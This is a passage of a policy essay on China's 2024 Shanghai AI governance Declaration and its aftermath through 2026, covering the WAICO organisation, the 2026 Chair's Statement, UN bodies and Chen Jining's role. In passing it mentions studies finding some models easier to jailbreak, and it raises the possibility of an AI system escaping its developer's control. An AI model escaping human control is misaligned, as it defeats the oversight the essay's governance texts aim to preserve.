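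A later Chinese pledge improved on the Declaration simply by including a number and a deadline. In July 2026 Beijing pledged 5,000 training and research opportunities for developing countries over five years, according to Asia Times. "Opportunity" is a loose unit, and training doesn't supply chips, but someone could count the opportunities by 2031. A Chinese action plan from the same month included better access to computing power among its eight areas, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

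### Does a text without obligations matter?

The whole Declaration, including the part on computing power, has no named signatories, deadlines, funding or review, so no government can be shown to have broken it. Roberts thinks it "carries little significance" in isolation.

The usual reply is that a statement of principles makes later, firmer agreements easier to reach, because governments get used to a shared vocabulary and negotiators can quote wording that others did not object to. Roberts himself says the Declaration should be understood as part of a wider Chinese effort to set out a vision and begin carrying it out. According to Dawn, experts also complained of vagueness in the declaration from India's 2026 AI summit, which they criticised as voluntary and non-binding.

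The reply works only if the harder agreements follow, and they may not. China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but few countries took it up, according to The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*. Even some governments that wanted binding rules did not support it. A statement of principles can also include more than this one does. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, but it had signatories, who set out a short agenda on shared evidence and risk-based policies and expected to meet again within the year.

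The objection is therefore right about the Declaration's text, though the reply may at most be right about how the Declaration was used later. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of an AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, which is better evidence for the reply than anything in the Declaration. But that agreement is a separate document, and the Initiative had already set out most of the same principles.

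## July 2024 to December 2026: what followed

### Early readings of the Declaration

In September 2024 Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that the Declaration proposed "concrete strategies" for cooperation, and praised it for not limiting cooperation to members of a group. The praise for openness is fair, but "concrete" is hard to accept for a text without deadlines or funding. Roberts, writing from outside China, was much less impressed than Cai.

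Cai was more critical of China's position in the world than of the Declaration. Cai estimated that China was about ten months behind the United States in large language models, and said it had "long lagged behind" in building international mechanisms and had too few platforms for putting its proposals into practice. Cai also read the Declaration alongside a separate Chinese position paper on military AI. That paper may be why the drafters left the subject out of the Declaration.

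Some governments soon accepted similar wording. In September 2024 China and African countries agreed on an action plan in Beijing that opposed technological monopolies and treated the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance, according to Lingua Sinica's *Activity Type*, a record of China's AI agreements. The African side welcomed Xi's 2023 Initiative by name. Chinese diplomats were often using "main channel" by then, so the phrase may not have come from the Declaration.

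### The 2025 Action Plan and a proposed organisation

China's next steps mostly concerned capacity-building. In September 2024 it presented a ten-action plan at the UN, and it founded a Group of Friends on capacity-building with Zambia, according to Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程*. The group has eighty members, counting both countries and UN bodies, and holds seminars and other events, according to Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Basu can't be right that the group also tabled the General Assembly's July 2024 resolution, because the group did not exist yet.

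On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Basu describes it as a thirteen-point road map that emphasises international cooperation on safety, computing power, data centres, networks, data standards and sustainable development. Much of this was already in the Declaration. The clearest addition was a reference to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had negotiated and adopted in September 2024. This tied China's support for the UN, which the Declaration had expressed only in general terms, to a specific agreement. The Compact led to two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly established in August 2025.

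Geopolitechs (2025) reported that day that Li had also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. His three suggestions to other countries were nearly the same as those of 2024, except that sharing the benefits of AI now came before innovation. Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China had not published a charter.

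### Xi Jinping and António Guterres in Shanghai

Xi attended the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, and Chen Jining presided over the opening ceremony. According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi called for open-source AI and shared innovation, for AI that is "secure and controllable", for respect between civilisations, and for better global governance.

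On security, Xi wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, which many Western safety researchers would support. He then urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. This was almost certainly a criticism of American controls on chips and models, and was more direct than the Declaration's promise to "avoid technical barriers".

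Xi also promised that China would develop AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). He said China would enable 30 countries to use MAZU, its AI weather-warning system. The 5,000 opportunities he offered to developing countries include "seminar programs", so some may be brief. The MAZU promise is easier to check, by counting the countries that use the system by 2031.

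The day after governments signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised Xi's 2023 Initiative and called WAICO its "natural development". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quoted this and his remark that every nation needs "a seat at the table", but left out his next sentence, so a reader could easily think he meant WAICO. The United Nations' *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026) gives the full speech, in which Guterres went on to say that the table "has now been built" through the UN's own Global Dialogue, which had met for the first time that month in Geneva.

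Guterres also asked that AI governance protect human rights and that humans control every life-and-death decision, requests that China's documents tend to omit. He was preparing recommendations for a Global Fund for AI to help developing countries. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network.

### From the Declaration to the Chair's Statement

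The Chinese hosts also issued a fifteen-point text, which Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* gives in English. A chair's statement is normally the host's own account of a meeting, and delegations don't have to approve it. Its status is therefore clearer than the Declaration's, whose "we" is unidentified.

| | Declaration, 2024 | Chair's Statement, 2026 |
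|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Controllability", undefined; human supervision when using AI against AI risks | Ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
| Frontier models | No clause | Leading companies should work "with prudence", add "necessary guardrails" and deploy models safely |
| AI agents | No clause | Clear limits on authority and behaviour; tracing and risk alerts |
| Crisis response | No clause | "Crisis management and emergency response mechanisms on a global scale" |
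| Capacity-building | Training and technology transfer, without the term | A prominent part of global governance; carry out the 2024 UN resolution |

The clause on human control restores a request from the 2023 Initiative that the Declaration had left out. It is stronger than anything on the subject in the Declaration because it covers AI in general, but the hosts did not explain how a government would show that a system was under control.

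The frontier clause is new and mostly about hacking. It describes the threat that advanced AI poses to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and then sets out the duties of "global leading AI enterprises". This is closer to the Bletchley Declaration than to the Shanghai one. The companies still have a lot of freedom because the hosts did not say which guardrails are necessary or name anyone to decide whether a company has enough.

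AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as booking travel or changing files on a company's computers. Under the Chair's Statement, an agent that books travel might have a spending limit, a list of actions that need a person's approval, and a log that investigators could read after a mistake. These requirements are sensible and more specific than the Declaration's "reviewed, monitored and traced". The call for global crisis mechanisms is much vaguer. It appears in a clause on terrorists and organised criminals, so it may not cover an accident or a system that escapes its developer's control.

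The English translators of the 2026 chair's statement mostly returned to "security" for *anquan*. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026), uses *anquan* in the phrases they translated as "security risks" and "safe deployment". The hosts dropped the Declaration's clause on disinformation and still included nothing on military AI or human rights.

### The WAICO agreement

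On 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance in AI and steer its development in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Members are to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and a "people-centered approach".

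WAICO has a council and a secretariat, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World. Its mandate covers capacity-building, technical standards, open-source AI, coordination with the UN, and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together).

The founders were:

- **Asia:** China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Oman
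- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia
- **Latin America:** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela
- **Europe:** Russia, Belarus and Serbia

Lingua Sinica noted that no major Western economy signed. India sent officials to the conference but did not join. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening, but Thailand was not a founder either.

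Two weeks later eight more countries signed, according to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. That brought the total to at least 37, about a fifth of the UN's membership. WAICO was apparently not yet working normally that autumn. In late September Zhao Caijing, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, still described getting it into operation as a task for the city.

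### Which themes gained an institution

Capacity-building gained the most. Besides WAICO and the Group of Friends, China set up an AI centre for the BRICS countries in Shanghai's Xuhui district in January 2025, and there is another for cooperation with Laos. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO is so far mostly a "container" for activities China was already running with individual countries. If she is right, the gain is smaller than the number of new bodies suggests. A permanent secretariat could still help small countries by giving them one office to approach instead of several Chinese ministries.

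The Declaration's call for a governance mechanism "of a global scope" also led to several bodies rather than one. China got WAICO, and UN members created the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel. Developing countries have a place in all three, so their "representation and voice" has improved somewhat. How much it has improved depends on voting rules and funding, and Blablová writes that little is known about WAICO's funding.

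Fair distribution of computing power was not put into practice. Chinese companies released capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, so agricultural scientists in a country without a data centre could start from a free model, but they would still need chips to train and run it. Alicia García Herrero, an economist also quoted by CEIAS, doubts that the companies can keep releasing such models, because a model that anyone can use earns its maker very little.

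International safety testing hasn't gained its own institution either. In the Chair's Statement, the hosts said they wanted countries to recognise one another's standards, which could spare companies from repeating the same tests in each market, but they did not assign this work to WAICO or anyone else. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable Western ones, and Blablová thinks WAICO could do some good by encouraging stricter testing.

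The UNIDO manufacturing centre launched alongside the Declaration had an institution from the start, but it was not prominent in 2026. It does not appear among Xi's offers to developing countries in the ministry's summary, or in the hosts' Chair's Statement. Gao Qiqi, a Fudan professor, also omitted it when he listed WAICO and the New Development Bank among Shanghai's international advantages in Shanghai Observer's *After the Plenum* (2026). The centre may still have been active, but these omissions suggest that officials had come to see WAICO as the better example of Shanghai's help to poorer countries.

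### Is the UN still the "main channel"?

The hosts left the phrase "main channel" out of the Chair's Statement and referred to the UN's "central role" in global governance. Xi, according to the ministry's English summary, spoke of its "important role". The change may be stylistic, since "central role" still gives the UN a prominent place. But Chinese officials had used the stronger phrase in both the 2024 and the 2025 documents, and they left it out in the year they founded an organisation outside the UN.

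Whether WAICO contradicts the phrase depends on what the phrase means. Jiang and Jiang, writing before the signing, also read it as non-exclusive. They think the UN should bring scattered efforts together, align their norms and provide public goods, with everyone else's active cooperation. A Shanghai organisation could fit that definition if it carried its work into the UN. But they also argue that governance efforts outside the UN hinder its role by dividing the field further. They had other bodies in mind, but the argument applies to WAICO too.

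WAICO's supporters mainly reply that its members follow the UN Charter, that any country can join, and that the hosts of the conference explicitly backed the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading international institution for AI, and Guterres's presence at the signing gave it some legitimacy. The support for the two UN bodies is the strongest of these points, because it commits China to processes it doesn't run. A government can cite the Charter without giving anything up, and open membership is worth less if the host pays most of the bills and chooses most of the staff. It is too early to know whether that will happen.

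Few of the critics expect China to abandon the UN. Basu predicts China will use WAICO to build agreement among members first and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Blablová similarly expects a "standing constituency" for Chinese positions there. Groups of countries often coordinate at the UN, as the European Union's members do. Such coordination becomes a problem if members feel obliged to support China in return for training or technology.

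Michael Caster of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that WAICO could matter without replacing existing bodies, because an organisation that trains officials and sets standards gradually shapes what counts as good practice. He fears that state control of information will come to seem normal. Caster urged Europeans to watch which countries followed Serbia into WAICO. Georgia had signed four days before his comments appeared. He also acknowledged that China's bid for leadership was so far "more aspirational than impactful".

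Kapoor and Saad argue that WAICO makes rival American and Chinese blocs more plausible. Its membership partly supports them, but Brazil, Kenya, Indonesia and South Africa are not reliable followers of Beijing and gain little by choosing one side. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institution, but the signings in July made that out of date. His broader expectation, that these countries will take what is useful from several powers without adopting China's whole view of AI, still seems right.

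American policy has probably done more than WAICO to weaken the UN's role. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He had told the UN Security Council much the same, according to Jiang and Jiang. The United States did sign the summit's non-binding statement, along with China and dozens of others, Dawn reported. But it would have refused almost any body with a mandate like WAICO's, so its absence is weak evidence about WAICO's merits. The absence of the European Union's members is stronger evidence, because they support international rules on AI and stayed out anyway.

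### Chen Jining's later statements

Chen kept speaking about AI until at least September 2026, usually as a city leader seeking talent and investment. On 24 July 2025 he met Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate known for his warnings about AI. According to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen called AI a strategic priority for Shanghai and said the goal of pooling expertise through the conference was to build a "robust governance framework".

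A year later, on 18 July 2026, Chen met the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He told Sutton that Xi's speech had shown the way to healthier, safer and more orderly AI development, according to Yicai's *陈吉宁会见图灵奖得主、Openmind研究院首席科学家理查德·萨顿* (2026). Chen had used nearly the same wording when he released the Declaration. Most of the reported conversation was about basic research and attracting scientists.

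Chen's most detailed known remarks on safety come from a study session on AI that Shanghai's leaders held on 25 August 2026. Zhou Bowen, who had complained in 2024 that safety work lagged behind capability, gave the lecture. Chen then set out six tasks, and safety was the fifth, after research, industrial uses, the business environment and talent. According to Yicai, he called for work on key safety technologies, regulation that varies by type and level of risk, and faster development of testing standards. The sixth task was international cooperation, including helping WAICO start operating.

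These instructions came from a policy that the city's Party committee had adopted on 24 July. Zhao writes that the policy includes research on aligning AI with human values and constraining its behaviour. She adds that models behave in ways their developers have not fully determined in advance. The Declaration has nothing so specific about technical safety. Chen's remarks in August therefore went further than his two sentences in 2024, but he was presenting a collective policy, so they are weak evidence of a personal interest in safety. On 11 September he visited an AI college in Shanghai and talked about original research, patriotism and links with industry. The Shanghai Municipal Government's account of the visit contains nothing about safety.

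The investigation announced on 24 November ended Chen's part in this work. An analyst told ABC News that he was the fourth sitting Politburo member to fall in the current round of purges. On 7 December his successor, Zhang Guoqing, told the city's officials to treat the case as a warning, and promised to balance development and security. Beijing News's account of Zhang's speech does not mention AI or WAICO. The July policy belongs to the Party committee and the agreement to the national government, so both will probably continue without Chen.
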